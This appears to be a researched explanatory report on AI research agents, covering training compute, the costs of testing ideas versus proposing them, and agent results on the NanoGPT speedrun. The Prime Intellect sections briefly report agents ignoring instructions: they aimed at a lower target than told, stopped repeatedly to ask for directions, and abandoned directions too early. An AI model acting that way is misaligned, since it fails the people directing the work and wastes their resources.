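# Automated AI research agents and the problem of verification: proposing ideas versus testing them at frontier scale

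## What happens between a research idea and a new AI model?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes changes to a model or its training, writes the code, runs experiments and interprets the results with little or no human help. AI companies increasingly rely on such agents to build their next models. Besides proposing changes, research requires verification, which means finding out by experiment whether a change improves a model at the scale where a company would use it. For the leading companies that is frontier scale, the size and computing budget of the largest training runs of the day. A run of that size is too expensive to do for every idea, so companies test ideas in smaller, cheaper experiments first. Almost everything a company believes about an idea before the large run comes from those tests.

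### How a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called weights, make up nearly all of the model's parameters. Large models have billions of parameters, and some have a trillion.

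At the start of training, the weights are random. The training program feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that came next, and calculates which way and how strongly to move each weight to reduce the error. These directions and strengths make up the gradient. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into changes in the weights, and its most important setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. The program then repeats this with the next batch.

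*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that this stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular style of behaviour. In post-training, developers adapt the base model to its purpose with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

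Researchers track pre-training by measuring the loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text it was not trained on. The error for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was one.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

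training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book How To Scale Your Model, explains where the six comes from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. To find the gradient, the program then works backwards through the layers. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, the second of which it needs to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes two more operations per parameter, so the total is six. The rule omits the work of comparing tokens with one another (attention), which in a large model outweighs the rest only for passages of roughly 64,000 tokens or more. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks,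 so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to that research group's database of AI models, applies the rule only to the parameters that are active for a given token.

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recounts how Hugging Face made SmolLM3, a small open model. Many of the company's tests trained a model with one billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which by the rule takes about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. SmolLM3 itself has three billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or some 700 times as much. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as 11,000 of the small tests.

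### One idea on its way to the frontier

Suppose a research agent proposes a new optimizer. The standard optimizer, Adam, gives each weight its own step size, based on how large that weight's recent gradients have been. The new optimizer would shrink the step further for any weight whose gradient keeps changing sign, on the theory that the weight is bouncing around its best value. This idea and its numbers are invented, but a real optimizer, Muon, is a useful comparison because it has progressed from small tests to very large models.

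When a research idea is first proposed, only an argument supports it. Such arguments are weak evidence in machine learning, where plausible ideas often fail. For example, Hugging Face notes that training on scientific papers does not produce stronger models and can even harm small ones, probably because the papers' style is so narrow, though one would expect them to be excellent training text.

Next the agent writes the code. It can check that the program runs and that it produces the numbers the formula requires on a tiny example, but these checks don't show whether the optimizer is any good. Code that runs can still be wrong. Hugging Face warns that a library upgrade or a two-line change can introduce subtle bugs that contaminate every later result. A bug can even make the optimizer look like an improvement. If the new code accidentally lets some of the test text into the training data,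 the loss will fall even if the optimizer is no better.

The agent first trains a small model with Adam and again with the new optimizer. It keeps everything else the same, because otherwise it could not tell which change made the difference. This is a proxy experiment, often called an "ablation", which researchers run to predict the result of a larger experiment. They can shrink the training data or the model. For some tests, Hugging Face kept the full three-billion-parameter model and cut the training text from 11 trillion tokens to 100 billion. Even with less text, running every test on a trillion-parameter model would have taken Moonshot AI too much compute, so for some tests it used a stand-in with three billion parameters, half a billion of them active.

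Suppose the loss is 3.000 with Adam and 2.990 with the new optimizer. A difference of 0.010 means little to people outside the field, so researchers often convert it into a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If Adam needs 5% more training compute to reach 2.990, the multiplier is 1.05.

The comparison may still be unfair. If an agent tunes its own optimizer extensively but runs Adam with textbook settings, the result reflects the difference in tuning. Using identical settings for both doesn't solve the problem. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* examined small tests of training data in which every dataset got the same settings to keep the comparison fair, and found that minor adjustments to those settings could change which dataset came out ahead. This concern applies at least as strongly to optimizers,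 since a learning rate that suits one may be quite wrong for another.

Two runs of the same recipe also end at slightly different losses by chance, because they start from different random weights and usually process the training text in a different order. This variation is called seed noise, after the "seed" number that starts a computer's random-number generator. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) therefore defines a recipe's loss as an average over the randomness of training, and any single run gives only one sample.

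Repeated small runs deal with this. Suppose that results from the same recipe have a standard deviation of 0.007. The difference between one run of each recipe then has a standard error of 0.007 × √2, or about 0.010. This is as large as the supposed gain, so the first result was almost no evidence of a real gain. With eight runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.007 × √(2/8), or 0.0035. If the gain stays at 0.010, it is nearly three times its standard error, which is decent evidence that the new recipe beats the old one in a model of this size. But repetition does not protect against a fault that all the runs share, such as a bug or a badly tuned Adam optimizer.

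A scaling ladder tests the idea beyond that size through a series of progressively larger training runs, in this case perhaps four pairs, each with ten times the compute of the pair before. The agent calculates the compute multiplier at every rung. If it stays at 1.05 or grows, the gain shows transfer across scale, meaning that it appears in large runs as well as small ones. If the multiplier falls from 1.05 to 1.03 to 1.00, the optimizer helps only small models. Researchers can also fit a curve through the rungs and extend it upwards, since loss tends to fall in a regular way as models, data and compute grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described this pattern with simple formulas. The top rung is still well short of the frontier, though, so estimating the gain at frontier scale requires extrapolation.

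In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts performance at small scale can safely be ruled out for large models, but one that helps needs longer runs on models closer to the final one before anyone should trust it. This is only one team's rule of thumb, and a company that follows it will miss ideas that help only in large models.

The last stage is the frontier run, which combines the optimizer with many other changes. This run shows how well the recipe works as a whole. But a company is unlikely to train its largest model a second time with Adam for comparison, so the optimizer's own contribution remains an estimate from the ladder.

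Large training runs also have problems that small ones do not. The optimizer Muon gives its update roughly equal strength in every direction. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) reports that Muon often gets better results than Adam, but also sudden jumps in the loss and weights that grow without limit. According to *Motif 3* (2026), training that model with Muon as the main optimizer required dividing Muon's calculations among many chips without duplicating work, fitting its data into memory, and limiting certain values inside the attention layers that grew too large. Moonshot AI did get Muon to work at a trillion parameters. *Dion3* (2026) attributes this partly to luck, because the training software of the time happened to store data in a layout that suited Muon, and later versions dropped that layout. The model also consisted mostly of small matrices, which kept Muon's extra arithmetic manageable.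 A small run on one machine would have revealed hardly any of this. Even at the modest size of SmolLM3, Hugging Face had to restart its main run after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected scaling problem.

### Three questions inside "verification"

The claim that an experiment has verified an idea can mean one of three things. The first is that the measured gain is real, and not the product of seed noise, a bug or unequal tuning. Repeated small runs and a careful reading of the code can largely establish this. The second is that the gain holds at larger scale, which requires a series of progressively larger runs and, strictly speaking, a run at frontier scale. The third is that the change makes the finished model better at what people want from it. Loss is an unreliable guide to this, even when it is measured perfectly.

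Hugging Face gives several reasons not to judge a model by its loss alone. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because encyclopaedia prose is easier to predict, but it is not necessarily more capable. Losses also can't be compared directly before and after a change in how text is split into tokens. And a change may affect mathematics or reasoning in particular without showing up in the average loss over all kinds of text. For these reasons, teams also test their small models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions. Post-training alters the model again after all the pre-training experiments are over.

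The Chinese company MiniMax faced the last two questions together. It had tried a form of attention that needs less computation, and smaller models using it did well on the benchmarks popular at the time. According to MiniMax's head of pre-training, as relayed by Hugging Face, larger models then showed "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require several linked steps. MiniMax did not use this form of attention in its next model, M2. Nothing in this account suggests that the early measurements were wrong, but they covered less than the company needed to know. Better benchmarks would not have fully solved this problem, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a model will be in practice.

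### What agents do now, and why the number of ideas can mislead

According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that people keep an advantage, for now, in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Researchers call this judgement research taste. The division of labour is changing quickly, however. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic as reporting that AI systems were doing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision by August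 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

Forecasters care about automated AI research because it could create a feedback loop, in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands, and could compress years of progress into months. But the number of researchers or ideas is a poor measure of progress if the number of tests does not grow too. Suppose a company spends half of each research cycle on ideas and code and half waiting for training runs. If agents make the first half ten times faster, the cycle shrinks to 55% of its old length, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If they make it instantaneous, the speed-up is only 2 times. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that the parts of a process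 that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic already reports signs of this limit, with human code review as a new bottleneck and far more new ideas and projects than the company has the capacity to pursue. It adds that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute.

The half-and-half split is an assumption, and agents might change it by picking better ideas to test or by getting more information out of each small run. GovAI cites preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could overcome obstacles such as tasks that are hard to automate. AISI is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and sees reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up.

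## Why does testing an idea cost so much more than proposing it?

A research agent can write down a new optimizer in minutes. To find out for certain whether it improves a frontier model, a company would have to train one with it, which takes months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many well-known problems, by contrast, have answers that are hard to find but easy to check.

### Why a claim about training has no short proof

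Finding two whole numbers above one whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check the answer, 89 and 97, with one multiplication. Computer scientists call such a pair a certificate, meaning evidence that lets others confirm an answer with much less work than it took to find. A mathematical proof can also be a certificate. If the proof is written in Lean, a formal language for proofs, a computer can check every step, often in seconds, even if the proof took years to find. And if an agent claims to have made a program faster, anyone can time the old and new versions.

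In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei names this pattern and also describes tasks that lack it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years. Wei adds that many scientific hypotheses are like this.

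Claims about large-scale training are hard to check without doing the training. The code for a new optimizer may be a few lines long, but you can't tell from the code what loss a trillion-parameter model will reach after 15 trillion tokens. Each update to the weights depends on all the earlier updates and on the text in the current batch, and nobody knows a shortcut through these steps that is accurate enough. Mathematicians have proved that some optimizers eventually approach a minimum, but such theorems usually assume a much simpler problem than training a neural network. They also mostly limit how badly an optimizer can do, which is too coarse to predict whether it will beat Adam by 1%. Scaling laws do predict actual losses, but researchers obtain them by fitting curves to finished training runs, so a new optimizer needs runs of its own before researchers can extend a curve.

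Testing an idea is expensive because someone has to train a model before its loss can be measured. The measurement itself costs almost nothing. Measuring the loss of Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 10 million tokens of fresh text takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at two operations per active parameter per token, or roughly a dollar's worth of chip time. Judging an essay is a different problem, because readers may never agree on what is good. Two researchers who disagree about an optimizer would probably agree about its effect on the loss once someone had trained the two large models needed to compare the results.

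Some changes to frontier training can be tested with little compute. If an agent rewrites part of the training program so that it produces the same numbers in less time, engineers can compare the outputs and time a few steps on the real machines. Testing takes much more compute when a change affects what the model learns, such as a new optimizer, architecture or mix of training text.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality with little noise, and solutions can be ranked by degree. A small training run comes fairly close to having all five. It takes hours instead of seconds, but the loss is an agreed measure that can rank candidates by small differences, a company can run thousands of tests at once, and repeating them reduces the noise. A frontier run also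 produces a loss that everyone can compare, but it takes months, and few companies could afford even two at once.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. As evidence, Wei observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but also notes that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without most of the properties that make a task easy to verify. This record therefore includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. If the law is roughly right, agents should become good at improving small models before large ones, though this doesn't mean they will fail at the large ones.

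People can also make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a program. Similarly, AI researchers can train a scaling ladder of models with Adam once and compare every new optimizer with it. This saves at most half the runs, because each new optimizer still needs its own. Researchers also have no reference results for a frontier model that nobody has trained.

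### The same imbalance in other sciences

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a similar problem across the sciences. Agents have made ideas "abundant and relatively cheap", but testing them is still slow and expensive, and the gap is widening in most disciplines.

One of its examples concerns how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade on the problem and had not yet published their answer. Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one was the team's own hypothesis. This is impressive evidence that an agent can propose a good idea. But Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his team had already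 done the work, and a laboratory that had not would have had five candidates to test.

Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. Peltz chose two, and the AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's blocked the scarring. The agent did better than the expert in this very small sample, but laboratory tests were still needed to identify which of its suggestions failed.

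Google DeepMind notes that people often see mathematics and computer science as exceptions, because the checking can happen inside a computer. AI research also happens inside computers, but its largest experiments are more like laboratory work than proof checking because they need scarce equipment and take months. The comparison is imperfect, since a company can shorten a training run by using more chips, while a laboratory can't make cells grow much faster by spending more.

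### What a test costs at each size

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, convert compute into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part before the last multiplication gives the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The share of the peak matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, training achieves 40% of this, and a chip-hour costs $2.50. Each chip-hour then provides 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 83 chip-hours, which cost about $210. The table applies the same assumptions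 to larger runs, so its prices are estimates, not what the companies paid.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | $210 |
| Hugging Face's small test, 45 billion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 190 | $470 |
| SmolLM3 | 2 × 10²³ | 140,000 | $350,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 million | $5.2 million |
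| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 25 million | $63 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $870 million |

Epoch AI used benchmark scores to make a low-precision estimate of the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost "a few $10M's to train", so the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

These prices depend heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training reaches 15% to 35% of the chip's peak speed and that an hour of chip time costs $1.50 to $3.00. With those ranges and the chip they assume, the $210 test could cost from about $145 to $675. The ratio between the top and bottom of the table is steadier. For the price of one run the size of Grok 4, a company could run about four million of the smallest tests, as long as both use the chips equally well.

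Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026. Epoch AI has a better estimate of its cost than the table's, a median of $490 million, based on the known number of H100-hours and a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. That implies about 240 million chip-hours, fewer than in the table and at a lower price per hour. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the cost of owning the chips, by spreading their purchase price over their useful life and adding the run's share to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. This gave the same median. At the electricity prices Epoch AI assumed, power made up only about 5% to 13% of the total, so nearly all the money went on hardware.

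The two methods do not always agree this closely. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on owned hardware. Developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements, so the researchers expected public rental prices to overstate the true cost.

Testing at frontier scale also gets more expensive every year. According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The price of a given amount of compute therefore falls by about 30% a year, which makes a test of fixed size cheaper. But last year's largest run used only a fifth of the compute of a run at the new frontier. After one year of growth at these rates, a run like Grok 4's would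 use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost about $1.7 billion. That may overestimate the size and cost of its successors, because Grok 4's run was unusually large for its time. Companies rarely publish the figures needed to check.

### What an idea costs

Suppose an agent reasons for 20,000 tokens about how to improve an optimizer and then writes a 2,000-token proposal. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the idea costs 55 cents.

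Turning an idea into working code costs more than proposing it. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, nine agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they worked for a total of 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 in compute. That is $22.50 per agent-hour, which covers running experiments as well as proposing ideas. If an agent needs an hour to code and debug the optimizer, $22.50 is a reasonable guess at the price.

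Testing an idea soon costs far more than proposing it. In the earlier example, eight small runs with Adam and eight with the new optimizer are enough to rule out most of the seed noise. At $210 per run, they cost about $3,400. The four-pair scaling ladder from that example starts at the same size and costs about $470,000, with nine-tenths of that spent on the largest pair. Those largest runs still use only about one four-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. A frontier run costs $490 million, nearly a billion times as much as proposing the idea.

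Most ideas are bad, but counting only the good ones does not close the gap between the cost of proposing an idea and the cost of testing it. Suppose that only one idea in a thousand is worth having. Generating a thousand ideas costs $550, and coding them all costs $22,500. Finding the good one means testing them all, which costs $210,000 with one small run per idea and would cost $490 billion with one frontier run per idea. The rarer good ideas are, the more tests it takes to find one. The gap would close only if agents could tell which ideas were good without testing them.

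The gap between the costs of proposing and testing an idea is probably growing. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, an idea of a given quality becomes nine times cheaper each year while a frontier run becomes 3.5 times more expensive, so the ratio between the two costs grows more than thirtyfold.

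Proposing and coding ideas can become a serious expense in total even when each idea costs very little, because companies can buy more ideas or have stronger models think for longer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Twelve such doublings would multiply it by 4,096, so this growth cannot go on for long.

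### What the price leaves out

A company that can pay for a frontier run still has to wait for it. A small test that needs 83 chip-hours finishes in about ten hours on eight chips. A frontier run of 240 million chip-hours takes 100 days, even on 100,000 chips. Researchers who need each result before they can design the next experiment could complete over 800 of the small tests in a year, but only three of the frontier runs. Doubling the number of chips would cut the wait for a frontier run to 50 days at best.

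Training runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times, and does not expect that to continue indefinitely. A long run commits a company to the chips and methods it had at the start, while competitors who start later can use better ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that chips and methods together improve threefold for each year a company delays its start. A run that must finish on a given date and lasts *d* years then achieves an amount proportional to *d* × 3⁻ᵈ. This is largest when *d* is 1/ln 3, or about 11 months, so a company planning a longer run would do better to start later. Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible run from the same considerations. This limit keeps the wait for a frontier result from growing forever, but the wait could still be most of a year.

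Chips used for one run can't be used for anything else until it ends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its compute that year went to research and development. If half the chips were available for research, a run on 100,000 of them would take up more than a tenth of the company's research capacity for over three months. In that time, the same chips could run nearly three million of the smallest tests. They could also serve customers or be rented to other companies. SpaceX, which now runs xAI's data centres, rents some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google.

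A frontier run gives little information about any single idea because it tests many changes at once. Suppose a new recipe combines 20 changes, each with a compute multiplier of 1.05 in the scaling ladders. If the gains multiply, the new recipe should be worth 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65 times as much compute. The company trains the model and finds that it is worth only 2.0 times as much, judging by a curve fitted to the old recipe's results. Perhaps 14 changes worked as expected and six did nothing, or all 20 worked a little less well than in the small runs, with a multiplier of 1.035 each, or 19 worked as expected and one did serious harm. These cases would produce almost the same final loss but call for different decisions about the next model. The 2.0 estimate may also be wrong, because it depends on the fitted curve.

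More frontier runs would resolve this, but they would be too expensive. Twenty effects and a baseline make 21 unknown numbers, so working them all out from frontier results alone would take at least 21 runs, which would cost about $10 billion at $490 million each. This estimate ignores seed noise and assumes that no change alters the effect of any other. If any combination of changes might interact, a company would have to run every possible recipe, and there are 2²⁰ of them, or just over a million.

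### A large run that disappointed

Grok 4 shows how little developers can learn from a large training run about the effect of each part of the training recipe. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model. Yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements to the training recipe that its competitors had made, which would fit with the importance other companies attach to experiments. The finished model cannot confirm this suspicion, because its data, architecture and post-training also differed from those of the competing models.

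Grok 4's training run finished, and the model was comparable with the best of its competitors. The result was still disappointing because an estimated $490 million had not bought a clear lead.

Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in a podcast interview quoted by Transformer that companies experiment before committing to a large training run to be sure "that you've algorithmically got the right thing". OpenAI has at times limited the size of its runs. It used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of its GPT models, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

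### How companies divide their compute

Frontier runs are expensive, but they don't take up most of an AI company's research budget. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

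Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, over 12-month periods that ended in 2025.

These percentages are rough. OpenAI does not publish the breakdown, so Epoch AI combined press reports of its total spending with estimates of what each released model cost to train, excluding the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run. Another Epoch AI analysis uses reported figures of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute in the same year. With a total of $4 billion, the share of the final runs would be about 12%, which is only a small change. MiniMax's share is more sensitive to which models are included, falling to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is very uncertain.

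The figures also measure spending in dollars. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs, so the final runs would make up a larger share if measured in FLOP. Some of the spending outside the final runs also goes to things other than verification, such as synthetic data used to train the next model. The roughly 90% that OpenAI spent outside the final runs is therefore an upper limit on what it paid to find out which ideas work.

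Still, knowing which ideas work is evidently a large part of what a leading company buys with its research compute. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learned which ideas had worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Companies behind the frontier should then need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to test it.

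Newer figures mostly separate research from serving customers, but they don't show how much of the research budget goes to final training runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for training and research and about $2.7 billion for serving customers, a split of roughly 60 to 40. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, even though Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly.

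Outsiders could learn more if companies regularly reported such figures. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements for the public to follow: how companies allocate compute, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee the agents.

Budgets have grown so fast that a single frontier run is no longer a large expense for the leading companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A run at Grok 4's price would be about 5% of that quarter's spending. An agent could propose a hundred ideas for $55, but testing each one with such a run would cost $49 billion in total, about as much as OpenAI has committed to spend on all its compute in 2026.

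## What have research agents found when experiments are cheap?

In the smallest useful training runs, testing an idea costs about as much as proposing it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The record run of March 2026 took 1.43 minutes, or 0.19 chip-hours, which costs 48 cents at $2.50 per chip-hour. An agent's proposal cost 55 cents in the estimate above. At these prices agents can test nearly every idea they have, so the contest suggests what they can find when verification barely limits them.

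### The loop and the contest

Research agents usually work in a loop. The agent reads the training program and earlier results, proposes a change, edits the code and trains a small model for a few minutes. If the loss is lower than the best version's, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. Computer scientists call this hill climbing, and the developer Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project is a well-known example. The agent doesn't need a theory of why a change works, but it can get stuck where no single change helps, even if two changes together would.

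The model in the speedrun has 124 million parameters, and contestants must reduce its loss on web text to 3.28. They can change the architecture, the optimizer, the settings and the low-level code, but not the chips or the target. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Every record comes with its code, so outsiders can see which ideas produced the progress.

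Most of these ideas were not deep. One contestant, for example, gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library. The records have been roughly sorted by depth, with an AI model helping to read the code. Shallow changes only adjust a setting or adopt a library, while moderate ones take real expertise. Deep changes are new ideas or surprising borrowings from elsewhere, and breakthroughs are new research that others then adopt widely. In this sorting, the shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and everything deeper multiplied that speed by only about 1.5.

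Contestants also borrowed more than they invented. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest for 1.6. Inventions became more common once the known methods had run out. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the optimizer Muon, which later worked in models with a trillion parameters. About a third of the records since then have been inventions.

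The official history credits four of the 77 records to specialised AI research agents, each jointly with a human. One agent merged several steps of the loss calculation into a single program for the chip, and another improved how such a program reads memory. A third changed how the chips share their work. The fourth, Station, raised the lowest learning rate used in training and fed the model shorter passages at first. It also found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

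None of the four contributions was deep. This is only weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, since four recent human records picked at random would look much the same. The record history lists only successes. It does not show how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

### Ten thousand runs by two agents

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger test, including its failures. The AI company, which builds tools for autonomous research, used a contest track that fixes the model, data and architecture. Contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. For two weeks in spring 2026, the company let two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code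 (running Opus 4.7), work on idle chips. They made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, an average of 1.4 chip-hours per run, or $3.50 at the price assumed above.

Both agents beat the best human result of 2,990 steps, Claude Code with 2,930 and Codex with 2,950. They did this largely by combining and tuning other people's ideas. They could read the contest's public submissions, and other contestants posted new methods during those two weeks. One of these, a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon, became a central part of both agents' best recipes. Claude Code found it only because the company had restarted the agent, which then looked at the latest submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions while it was running.

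Prime Intellect also tested the agents without such borrowing, in a round where every idea had to pass a novelty check that ruled out recombinations of ideas from the leaderboard, published papers and the agents' own earlier results. None of the many ideas the agents wrote up improved on the baseline. Some may have deserved a better test, because the agents often tried a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate to suit it, and Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down at the end of training, when much of the improvement in loss appears. The company suspects that the agents dropped some promising directions too soon for such reasons.

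People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules or to pull an agent away from a method it had fixated on. They made an important correction early on, when the agents were aiming only to beat 3,500 steps despite written instructions to keep improving on each new record. Claude Code also kept stopping to ask for directions despite instructions not to, and spent about 22 hours of the first round idle as a result. Codex hardly ever stopped, but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

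Both agents tended to add components and rarely removed any. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code test its best recipe with one component left out at a time, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been making the recipe worse. Such tests made up only about 5% of all runs.

### Eighteen models and the eight-run rule

In August 2026 the company repeated the exercise with more models and gave them less help. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs, some lasting more than a week, by 18 models on the same track. Each agent had a machine with eight H200 chips and no internet access. It received a rulebook and the training script with ordinary settings, and it was told that a better method existed.

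An agent could explore freely, but to claim a record it had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds. A checking program accepted the claim only if the average of the eight losses was below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the contest's target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a one-in-a-thousand result lies about 3.1 standard errors from the average. The margin therefore implies a standard error of 0.00046 for the average of eight runs, and seed noise of 0.00046 × √8, or about 0.0013, for a single run.

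Under this rule, the starting recipe needed 3,290 steps. The human record had meanwhile fallen to 2,600, which is 690 fewer. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap (564 of 690 steps). The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Result after 24 hours | Length of best run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 8.7 |
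| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 | 3.0 |
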